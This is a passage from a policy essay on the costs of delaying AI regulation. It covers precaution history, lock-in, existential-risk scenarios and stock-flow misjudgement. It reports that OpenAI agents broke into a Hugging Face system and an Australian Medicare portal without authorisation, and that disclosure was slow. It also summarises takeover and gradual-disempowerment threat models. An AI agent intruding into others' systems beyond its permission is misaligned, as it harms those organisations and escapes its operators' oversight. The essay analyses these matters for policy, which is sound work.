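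OpenAI discovered the other incident when it searched its records for behaviour similar to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 18 June, an agent researching medical spending had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without authorisation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not inform Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. The agency's staff found the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

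| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Detection | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 19 July at OpenAI | By 12 August at OpenAI |
| Attribution to OpenAI's agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Affected organisation hears from OpenAI | By 21 July | Email sent 10 September, found 11 September |
| First response | OpenAI begins stopping tests on 19 July | Services Australia confirms the weakness on 15 September |

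The Medicare delay was much longer but did less damage. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The intrusion didn't get worse during the 84 days before OpenAI sent its email, but the weakness in the portal remained, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

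OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it would have been better to warn earlier, based on partial information. He was probably right, since Services Australia could have begun repairs while OpenAI kept checking. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without the email.

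Australian law already prohibited computer intrusions, but it did not require OpenAI to report this one. On 10 November, 145 days after the agent entered the portal, the government accepted a review's recommendations on reporting such incidents. It plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review itself creates no duty and sets no starting date. For now, detection depends largely on what companies choose to disclose.

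### Asbestos and the ozone layer

Older technologies show how long it can take to recognise a harm and act on it. The European Environment Agency's collection of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos in use until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after a person breathes in the fibres, and it still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain. The ban protects people from new exposure but cannot remove the fibres already in their lungs.

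In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. They identified the cause before anyone had detected most of the damage, including the hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and rich countries ended most production by 1996. But only around 1% of the CFC-12 in the atmosphere, one of the main types, disappears each year, so halving the stock takes about 70 years even after all emissions stop. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover in the 2060s.

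The response to CFCs was fairly quick by the standards of environmental policy, but its effect was slow. The treaty came 13 years after the warning, and rich countries took another nine years to comply. If governments had waited until the damage was obvious to everyone, more CFCs would have built up in the atmosphere, where nobody could remove them.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* suggests that decisions take so long partly because the costs of prevention usually arrive soon and fall on particular companies, while the costs of inaction are less tangible and come later. The agency also blames companies that oppose precaution to protect their profits, and scientists who want very strong evidence before accepting that something causes harm. The agency favours precaution, so its diagnosis is not neutral, but the difference in who bears the costs, and when, applies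 equally to AI.

Chatbots have been widely used only since late 2022, so it is too early to know whether AI causes any harm that takes as long to appear as mesothelioma.

### How common are false alarms?

A government that acts on early warnings will sometimes act on a mistaken one. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons*, tried to find out how often this has happened. They collected 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a health or environmental risk unnecessarily. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the government had regulated and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale they used) that the suspected risk was not real.

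Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. One was the United States' 1976 vaccination programme against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The other three concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation and rules that reduced one risk while creating another. The false alarms mostly cost money, but the swine flu programme also caused some deaths.

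Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their evidence shows that critics exaggerated how many of these cases were false alarms, but not that only 4 in 88 precautions are unnecessary, because the undecided cases may turn out either way. If we count only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks, about 12% were false alarms. Even that figure comes from lists that critics drew up to make a point, not from a random sample of regulations.

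The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group critical of the precautionary principle, objects to the definition in an article published by Cambridge Network. It argues that the confidence threshold is subjective, and that a scare doesn't count unless a government regulates. Its example is the MMR vaccine, which some parents refused because of unfounded fears, and children caught dangerous diseases as a result. The Alliance wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner consider the science on MMR unsettled, when they list it as an alarm that led to no regulation. But it makes a fair broader point that false alarms can do serious harm without any new rule, and a study of regulations will miss that harm.

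### The cases nobody collects

The first volume of *Late lessons* has a larger selection problem, because all its cases were hazards on which governments had failed to act in time. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions, but according to Hansen and Tickner, no suitable ones emerged. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium bug as candidates for later study. The second volume also includes five stories that, according to PreventionWeb, show the benefits of responding quickly to early warnings.

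Even with these additions, such collections leave out harmless technologies that nobody regulated. Suppose 1,000 new products come onto the market and 20 prove seriously harmful. A book about those 20 would show governments waiting too long every time, although waiting was right for the other 980. Early rules for all 1,000 might still be worthwhile if the 20 did enormous damage and the rules were cheap. To judge that, we would need the costs across all 1,000 products, which a book about the 20 wouldn't include.

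The same selection affects the length of the delays. *Late lessons* covers cases chosen because the response came late, so a typical hazard probably gets a faster response than asbestos did. The delays measured for recent AI incidents are biased the other way, because the incidents that take longest to find are still missing from the record. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. An intrusion from that month still undiscovered in December 2026 would have gone unnoticed for more than a year.

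## Can early choices about AI become too costly to change?

Long delays matter more when lock-in prevents governments from making up for them later. Lock-in is a state in which changing course has become very difficult or impossible. It can develop without an accident or a hidden harm, as people gradually arrange their work, equipment and politics around a technology until it is hard to abandon. Some researchers also argue that AI could lead to irreversible outcomes.

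### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market where each of two competing technologies improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. An AI system can likewise become more useful as other companies build add-ons for it and more workers learn to use it.

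Suppose hospitals choose between two AI systems, A and B, one at a time and in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. A hospital gets a benefit of 10 if it chooses the system it prefers and 7 if it chooses the other, plus 1 for every hospital already using the system it chooses.

| Hospital | Prefers | Benefit from A | Benefit from B | Chooses | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | A | 1 |
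| 2 | A | 11 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 10 | B | 1 |
| 4 | A | 12 | 8 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 13 | 8 | A | 3 |
| 6 | A | 14 | 8 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 12 | 11 | A | 5 |

The seventh hospital prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead now outweighs that preference. Every later hospital will choose A too. If more of the early hospitals had happened to prefer B, B would have won. On average, it takes 16 hospitals for one system to get a lead of four. Arthur points out in an earlier paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, that early luck may not even out over time under increasing returns.

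The two systems are equally good in this example, so it hardly matters which one wins. But a market can also settle on the worse technology. Suppose A initially gives every hospital a benefit of 10, and B gives 7. Each hospital that adopts A raises its benefit to later adopters by 1, while each that adopts B raises its benefit by 2. The first hospital chooses A, and so does every hospital after it. After 100 adoptions, A is worth 110 to the next hospital, but B would have been worth 207 if those 100 hospitals had chosen it instead.

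A government could correct this by paying new hospitals to choose B until B no longer needed the help. If it started before anyone had adopted A, it would have to pay only two hospitals, a total of 4. After ten hospitals had adopted A, the total would be 49, and after a hundred it would be 2,704. This is why Arthur concludes that it is hard to undo lock-in with ordinary taxes and subsidies. Paying 2,704 might still be worthwhile if thousands of hospitals had yet to choose, but a government that waited that long to learn which system was better would pay almost 700 times as much as one that started before anyone had adopted A.

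### How often do markets choose badly?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often lock in a bad technology. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they re-examined the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat the faster Dvorak layout only because typists had already learned it. August Dvorak seems to have been involved in the wartime US Navy study that produced the best-known evidence for his layout. A more careful test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists.

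The same doubt applies to other examples. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile of the economist, mentions Google overtaking Yahoo and AltaVista, but many people switched to Google because they thought it was better.

Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that whoever owns a better technology has a reason to prevent lock-in. In the hospital example, B's maker would be willing to pay 4 to win over the first two hospitals, because it could earn the money back from later ones. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they say an early choice counts as a market failure only if people could have known at the time that a better one was available, since otherwise critics are judging it with hindsight.

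This argument is strong when buyers bear the consequences of their own choices, but much weaker when the harm falls on other people. The maker of an AI model that is harder to use for fraud can't collect money from the strangers who were never defrauded, so it has less reason to subsidize early adopters. The point about hindsight doesn't help the case for waiting much either, because a choice can be expensive to undo even if nobody could have known it was wrong.

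### Equipment and skills

Equipment creates lock-in because its owner can't recover the money already spent on it. Suppose an AI system costs 100 a year, of which 60 pays for the data centre and 40 for running the system. Before the data centre is built, a safer system that costs 80 a year would be cheaper. Afterward, the owner has to pay the 60 either way, so switching saves money only if the safer system costs less than 40 a year.

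This kind of lock-in lasts only as long as the equipment does. AI chips are usually out of date within several years, though buildings and power stations can last for decades. A data centre can also run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one. Heavy investment in data centres therefore commits a country more to using a lot of computing power than to any particular use of AI.

Skills may be harder to replace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. This can start before AI is able to do the work. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial by Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors did not do significantly worse after losing AI than before they had it, but they had learned the procedure without it. If a profession stops training beginners,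 its skills disappear as its members retire. Rebuilding them is possible, but it is expensive, takes years and requires teachers.

### A race against a new interest group

Even if people could still change course at a reasonable cost, a government may no longer have the political power to make them. In a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Stanford political economist Steven Callander (2025) describes AI regulation as a race. Policymakers learn what AI does mostly by watching people use it, but as use grows, so does the industry, which can turn its size into political influence. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules.

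In Gans's model, adoption is either reversible or irreversible from the start, but in Callander's account it becomes less reversible as the industry grows. Waiting for evidence therefore also makes the evidence harder to act on. As an invented example, suppose that each year a policymaker who doesn't yet know the right rule has a 30% chance of finding it, while her chance of being able to pass it falls by a fifth.

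| Years of waiting | Knows the right rule | Can still pass it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| 3 | 66% | 51% | 34% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 27% |
| 10 | 97% | 11% | 10% |

Some waiting is worthwhile here, but after the third year the policymaker loses power faster than she gains knowledge.

Callander's main evidence is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. He also expects the first AI companies to lobby for technical standards that favour their own methods. Newcomers would then have a reason to copy those methods even if others were better.

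The argument depends on market power turning into political power, and one industry's donations are weak evidence that this will happen with AI. Callander himself says the two don't rise in direct proportion. An industry's influence depends on how many voters it employs and where they live, how much money it has and how sympathetic the public is. Governments have also regulated carmakers, banks and tobacco companies after they became powerful, though often late. A rich AI industry might still fail to block regulation if it threatened many people's jobs.

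Callander suggests creating an independent agency before the industry becomes strong, or keeping the richest AI companies separate from those that employ the most people. An agency could make waiting much safer. In the example, if the agency's power to act fell by only 5% a year, the best time to act would be the sixth year, with a 65% chance of success. But Callander acknowledges that the industry could capture the agency.

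### Workers who don't come back

A government can also act too late for the people AI has already harmed. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which AI eventually takes over 35% of jobs, either slowly or quickly. Workers who lose their jobs wait for a limited number of retraining places. When too many people are waiting, some leave the labour force permanently.

In the model, job losses peak after 20 years if adoption is slow, at about 1.3% of the workforce a year, and after three years if it is fast, at almost 9%. Labour force participation starts at 100% and ends at 93.2% with slow adoption and 85.3% with fast adoption, although AI takes over the same number of jobs in both cases. Wages can be a misleading measure of the damage, because in the long run people in the jobs that AI can't do earn more after fast adoption, since fewer workers are left to compete for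 those jobs.

The loss is permanent because the model assumes that nobody returns to work after giving up. If 5% of those people came back each year, nearly two-thirds of the loss would be gone 20 years after the last worker left. Levy Yeyati also acknowledges that the model leaves out some wage growth and therefore overstates how many people leave. The two speeds in the model, 0.15 and 1.0, both fall outside the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that Levy Yeyati estimates for actual AI adoption.

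Levy Yeyati cites research on parts of the United States that faced competition from Chinese imports, where job and wage losses lasted more than a decade and many people left the labour force permanently. A government that waited for similar losses from AI to appear in the statistics could still slow adoption, but it would have trouble bringing those workers back. It could do more by expanding retraining beforehand, which in the model also makes faster adoption safe.

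### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Some researchers think that AI could permanently damage humanity. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), defines existential risk as the possibility of human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential, and distinguishes two ways this could happen.

A decisive catastrophe is sudden. In the usual version, someone builds an AI far more capable than people, its goals conflict with ours, and it gains resources and influence until nobody can stop it. The last step is the least certain, because other people, companies and AI systems would try to prevent it. The evidence for it is mostly theoretical. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, but OpenAI was able to stop the tests. If a decisive catastrophe is possible, though, a government can't safely wait for clear evidence,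 because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed public trust, and household devices are full of security holes. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust one another fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

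This possibility creates a different problem with waiting to regulate. A regulator might see every one of these harms early but decide each time that it is too small to justify a new rule, and so find no reason to act until the blackout.

It is much less clear that such a collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. She cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and daily life almost everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh says researchers still need to model how the harms interact and test those models against historical data.

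Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. In reality, people who are losing their jobs or privacy tend to organise against it. The criticism is slightly too strong, since Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but she assumes the overall trend is downward. Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the outcome safe, because Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict even before the technology arrives.

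### Losing influence little by little

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems do what their owners ask and people still lose control. Their premise is that economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. For more than a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to labour.

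If AI does most of the work people do now better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't. Governments that depend on taxes from AI companies will have less reason to listen to voters. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies would be spending money to influence it too. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence without anyone planning it.

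Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from countries that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, where governments often answer less to their citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Most pensioners don't work, and governments still take their votes seriously. So people can keep political power after others stop needing their labour, at least when strong institutions already protect that power. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners have working relatives and that no society has ever been able to do without human workers altogether.

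Jedlička's objection applies here too, because a population losing its income and influence would probably fight back while it still could. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between companies and between countries to make fighting back difficult. They consider limits on AI's role mostly stopgaps, since a country that adopts them gives up some of the economic benefits. They think people can still intervene, but they say nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the process. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but presents it as an unlikely extreme.

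### AI as a normal technology

The time left to correct early choices depends partly on how fast AI spreads. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations will take decades to absorb AI, however quickly the models improve. Factories needed several decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. The share of adults who have used it is probably higher now, but that doesn't mean they depend on it.

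Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to limits on who can have powerful AI. They argue that such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone badly exposed if the limits failed. They do support acting now to reduce uncertainty, through measures such as reporting accidents and disclosing how AI is used.

If they are right, governments have more time before most kinds of lock-in become serious. But an organisation that takes 20 years to build its work around AI may need nearly as long to stop using it. Slow adoption also gives little protection against harms that a few users can cause, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

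*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the mental work that people do, arrived soon. They therefore disagree largely about whether and when it will arrive. They also agreed that governments need to be able to track the industry's progress.

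### Could values be fixed forever?

The most extreme claim about lock-in comes from *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of goals perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years.

Human institutions change because their members die and their successors disagree. A digital institution could keep many copies of its goals and correct any copy that differed from the majority. If five copies each have an independent 1% chance of damage per year, and the institution repairs them every year, the chance that most of them fail in the same year is about one in 100,000. With 15 copies, it is less than one in a trillion. AGI systems could interpret the goals in new situations and check one another for drift. If the institution also had more power than all its rivals, nobody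 could force it to change.

Storing the goals is easier than meeting the argument's other two requirements, which are that someone learn to make AGI follow them reliably and that one institution become dominant. The essay *What is lock-in?* quotes a similar condition from Riedel, that values are locked in if a single agent with stable values makes the decisions at the highest level. Nothing like this has ever existed, so the only evidence is reasoning about what the technology would allow. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such lock-in would be feasible, but that doesn't establish how likely it is.

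### When a small probability is enough

The case for waiting to regulate assumes that people will be able to act on what they learn. An outcome that removes this ability also removes the benefit of waiting, because better evidence would come too late to use. The risk of such an outcome also grows the longer people wait. If the chance is 1% each year, it is almost 10% over ten years and about 40% over fifty.

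Even a much smaller risk can make waiting a mistake. Suppose that delaying a rule for a year has a benefit of 10, and that permanent loss of control would do 10,000 in harm. Waiting is then a mistake if it raises the probability of that loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. This reasoning doesn't require catastrophe to be likely, just as people insure their homes against fire without thinking a fire is likely.

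But if the loss can be as large as we like, the argument would support almost any rule that someone claimed might help. If permanent loss of control counts as a loss of a billion, waiting is a mistake even if it raises the probability of that loss by only a little more than one in 100 million, which nobody can tell from zero. The argument would also support the opposite policy, because a critic could say that a powerful AI regulator has a one in 100 million chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship and conclude that we must never create one.

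The argument is therefore convincing only if there is some evidence for how the permanent outcome would come about, and reason to think the proposed rule would reduce the overall risk. There is a fairly good case for a rule against publishing the weights of a model that could help make biological weapons, because the danger is specific and nobody can recall the copies. The possibility that values could stay fixed for a trillion years is a good reason to oppose giving any one company or government complete control over advanced AI, but it is little help in deciding whether to delay the EU's rules on high-risk systems.

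### Rules can lock in too

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wants to wait to regulate AI. According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, an introduction to his interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and considers AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. But he worries that early rules would "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". He is also less troubled than Kulveit and colleagues by losing control, and suggests in the interview that people may have lost control of technology 50,000 years ago.

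Rules can also create increasing returns. Companies that have paid to comply with a licensing system have a reason to defend it, because it hinders new competitors. Each company that joins also adds to the number of lawyers, auditors and officials whose jobs depend on the system. Kulveit and colleagues see a related danger in relying on the state to protect people from AI. If most citizens came to live on government payments, power would shift from them to the government.

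Bad rules are usually easier to undo than the worst outcomes described here. A legislature can repeal a bad law, though it seldom does, while people who have permanently lost political control can't vote to get it back. But Ball's objection is strong against rules that give lasting power to a regulator or a few licensed companies, because those rules could produce the kind of concentrated power they were meant to prevent. It is much weaker against a duty to report accidents, which gives nobody lasting power.

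## Do people misjudge effects that accumulate?

When officials or voters decide that action on a harm can wait, they usually judge by intuition how fast the harm will grow and how soon it will shrink once someone acts. Since 2000, experiments have found that many people, including trained engineers, misjudge this even in simple cases. They expect a stock, or accumulated amount, to rise and fall in step with its inflow, an error researchers call stock-flow failure. People who make this error will expect a harm to stop growing once its source stops growing, so they will think waiting is safer than it is.

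### The bathtub task

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, showed business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a graph of the water entering and leaving a bathtub, and asked them to draw how much water the tub held over time. In the easier version, the tub starts with 100 litres. The drain removes 50 litres a second throughout, while the tap alternates between adding 75 litres a second for four seconds and 25 for the next four. The tub therefore gains 25 litres a second until it holds 200, then loses water at the same rate until it is back to 100.

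In the harder version, the drain still removes 50 litres a second, but the flow from the tap falls steadily from 100 litres a second to nothing over four seconds, then climbs back to 100 over the next four. When is the tub fullest?

The water is highest after two seconds, when it flows in and out at the same rate. Until then the inflow is falling but still exceeds the outflow, so the water rises from 100 litres to 150. It is lowest after six seconds, at 50 litres, although the inflow has been increasing for two seconds by then.

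Another task added a delay. A factory's weekly orders suddenly rise from 10,000 to 11,000 items, but the factory needs four weeks to change its production. If production stays at 10,000 for those four weeks, the warehouse loses 4,000 items. Raising production to 11,000 would only stop the loss. To refill the warehouse, the factory has to produce more than it sells for a while, for example 12,000 items a week for four weeks. Similarly, a regulator who acts late and wants to bring a harm back to its earlier level has to do more than stop it from growing.

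The students did badly, although the tasks needed only simple arithmetic. Researchers had usually attributed people's struggles with managing complicated systems to the complexity. Booth Sweeney and Sterman concluded that people also have trouble with the simple parts that make up such systems.

### The climate task

Many of the students had drawn the water in the tub with the same shape as the inflow. In *Cloudy skies*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney tested whether people make the same mistake about the climate. They gave MIT students, at least two-thirds of whom had technical degrees, a short text based on a United Nations report. It explained that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had risen from about 280 parts per million before the industrial revolution to about 370, and that nature was removing about half as much each year as people emitted.

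One group was then asked to imagine the level rising gradually to 400 parts per million, about 8% higher, and staying there from 2100. The other was asked to imagine it falling to 340, about 8% lower. Both groups chose what would have to happen to emissions.

| Emissions would have to | If the level rises to 400 | If the level falls to 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rising until 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Rise by about 8%, then level off | 21% | 0% |
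| Rise by less than 8%, then level off | 20% | 2% |
| Level off now | 14% | 7% |
| Fall gradually by about 8%, then level off | 7% | 23% |
| Fall gradually by more than 8%, then level off | 18% (correct) | 22% |
| Drop at once by more than 8%, then level off | 14% | 44% (correct) |

The level stops rising only when emissions fall to the amount that nature removes, which means a cut of roughly half. In the first group, 18% chose the correct answer and 47% thought emissions could go on rising. The second group did better, but that isn't good evidence that they understood more, because the level in their question was falling, and someone who merely matched the shapes of the graphs would also have chosen a fall in emissions. One student explained that all the graphs seemed to look alike.

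Sterman and Booth Sweeney also asked students to imagine that all human emissions of carbon dioxide stopped in 2000. Only 22% of the MIT students who drew the carbon dioxide level correctly showed it peaking and then slowly declining. The most common mistake was to draw it staying flat. About 36% drew a temperature path that was marked correct, but this result is less reliable because the answer key came from a 1997 model in which warming continued for about 30 years after emissions ended. Newer models mostly show temperatures staying roughly level, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

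The two researchers later had 212 MIT graduate students sketch the emissions path themselves. 84% drew paths that were inconsistent with how carbon dioxide accumulates. Nearly two-thirds had carbon dioxide levelling off while emissions stayed above removal, which is like expecting the water level in a bathtub to hold steady while it fills faster than it drains.

Other researchers have repeated the task many times. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (Xie, Hurlstone and Walker, 2018) reports that between 6% and 44% of people answered correctly in earlier studies. People involved in a research project on the effects of climate change also did badly, though they resemble policymakers more than students do.

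The students may not have tried very hard. In *Cloudy skies*, they received no pay or grade for the tasks, and those who did the zero-emissions task had about ten minutes. Sterman and Booth Sweeney accept that more time or a reward might have helped, but they cite a review of other experiments in which payment sometimes improved people's judgement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made it worse. They also point out that most people form their views on climate policy quickly and with less information than the students had.

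### Why waiting works for a kettle

Sterman's explanation is that waiting works very well for most everyday tasks. A cook can ignore a kettle until it whistles because the water boils, the kettle whistles and the cook responds almost at once. A person filling a bath can simply watch the water and turn off the tap when it is high enough. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that people have had little reason to develop an intuition for how flows build up, since they can usually see how much has accumulated.

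Waiting to act fails when delays are long. If a kettle whistled 20 minutes late, a litre of water on a powerful burner could already have boiled away. In climate policy, a law takes time to cut emissions, lower emissions take time to reduce the concentration of carbon dioxide, and that reduction takes time to affect temperatures, ice sheets and harvests. By the time the damage is obvious, more is already on the way. Sterman concludes that emissions cuts must come long before the harm they are meant to prevent.

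In technical terms, he says that people who recommend waiting treat the climate as roughly a "first-order linear system with a short time constant". The simplest example is a single stock that loses a fixed share of itself in each period. Once the inflow stops, the share that remains after time t is

share remaining = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the time constant. If τ is one week, less than 2% of the stock remains after four weeks, so someone who waits can correct a mistake quickly. If τ is ten years, 90% remains after one year. The real climate is also less orderly than this model, because warming can feed on itself or cause abrupt changes that nobody can reverse.

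Sterman's argument therefore applies only when the harm comes from an accumulated stock rather than the current inflow, the stock drains slowly, and the damage becomes visible late. As with the kettle, some AI harms can be corrected quickly, such as OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update. But the stock of downloaded copies of an open-weight model barely drains. So the argument doesn't settle whether to wait to regulate AI in general, but it does explain why experience with quick corrections is a poor guide to harms that accumulate.

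### Do people misunderstand stocks, or only graphs?

Many people find graphs difficult, so the students might have understood bathtubs but failed to draw what they knew. Fischer and Degen, in *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, describe a test of this by Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), who gave participants the numbers of people entering and leaving a department store.

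| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leave | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

The store is fullest at the end of the sixth minute and stays that full through the seventh. At least as many people enter as leave in each minute until then, and after that more leave than enter. The fourth minute is a tempting answer because the most people enter then.

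Cronin and his co-authors presented figures on customers entering and leaving a store as a line graph, a bar chart, a table or text. In every format, most people could say when the most customers entered or left, but only a minority could work out when the store was fullest or emptiest. The researchers concluded that people could read the information but reasoned about it incorrectly.

Fischer and Degen disagree. They point out that anyone can find the busiest minute by picking the largest number, without understanding the display. They also suspect that a page full of numbers encourages people to calculate instead of thinking about how the store fills. In their own version of the text, 6 of 15 people answered correctly. When another 15 people were also told that the store held 32 customers at the start, 12 answered correctly. The starting number doesn't affect which minute is the fullest,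 but it gives people a figure to calculate from.

They then removed almost all the numbers. In their main experiment, 107 of the 277 participants each answered one question in words. In one of these questions, someone has spent ten minutes filling a bathtub that has a leaky drain. The water is now at the right level, and the person has to decide whether to open the tap further, leave it alone or close it a little.

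| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Graph, as in the original experiments | 16% |
| Graph, with more information about the starting stock and the outflow | 40% |
| Verbal question about carbon dioxide | 70% |
| Verbal question about a piggy bank | 90% |
| Verbal question about a bathtub | 98% |

Some people also knew the answer but couldn't draw it. When Fischer and Degen asked how to keep the number of children on a playground constant, most people correctly said that as many must arrive as leave, but only 35% could draw this. The two lines should overlap, but 22% drew them parallel, one above the other. Some people who sketched emissions above removal in the climate task may have made the same mistake.

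These results show that most people understand the principle of a bathtub, but they are weaker evidence that people can use it. Anyone who has run a bath knows to turn down the tap when the water is high enough, without thinking about flows. Only about 36 people answered each verbal question, and nearly a third of them got the carbon dioxide question wrong even in the easiest format. Difficulty with drawing also can't explain all the poor results in *Cloudy skies*, because students chose from written answers in the task where carbon dioxide levels off at 400 or 340 parts per million, and only 18% of the first group got it right.

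Policymakers usually also need to know how much action is needed. In the earlier example of security flaws, a government that acts after a year must cut the inflow by more than 54% for the total to fall. Someone who knows only that a smaller inflow helps might support a 20% cut and expect the total to fall. Officials also tend to receive such information as graphs and figures, the formats in which people do worst.

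### What helps

Several researchers have tried telling people to think of the atmosphere as a bathtub. Xie and colleagues call the improvements minor. In *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017) write that experiments by Guy and colleagues and by Newell and colleagues suggest an analogy's success depends on what it compares the atmosphere to, whether graphs come with it and how educated the reader is. A university course on stocks and flows helps more, but few voters or legislators will take one.

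Practice with feedback also helps. Sewell and colleagues describe an experiment by Moxnes and Saysel in which people who saw the effects of their chosen emissions decade by decade did better than those who did not. In a similar experiment, Dutt and Gonzalez found that people controlled a simulated climate better when they received feedback more often and when the climate responded faster. Slow harms provide neither frequent feedback nor a fast response. A regulator can learn from experience how to deal with faulty updates, but she may get only one chance to deal with a harm that takes 20 years to appear.

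Discussion may be more practical. Xie and colleagues asked 141 students and staff at the University of Western Australia to choose which of four graphs showed emissions that would stabilise carbon dioxide. Some then had ten minutes to reconsider alone. Others discussed the question online, in pairs or groups of four, and had to agree on an answer.

| | Correct at first, individually | Correct afterwards |
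|---|---|---|
| 21 people alone | 38% | 38% |
| 20 pairs | 53% | 65% |
| 20 groups of four | 41% | 75% |

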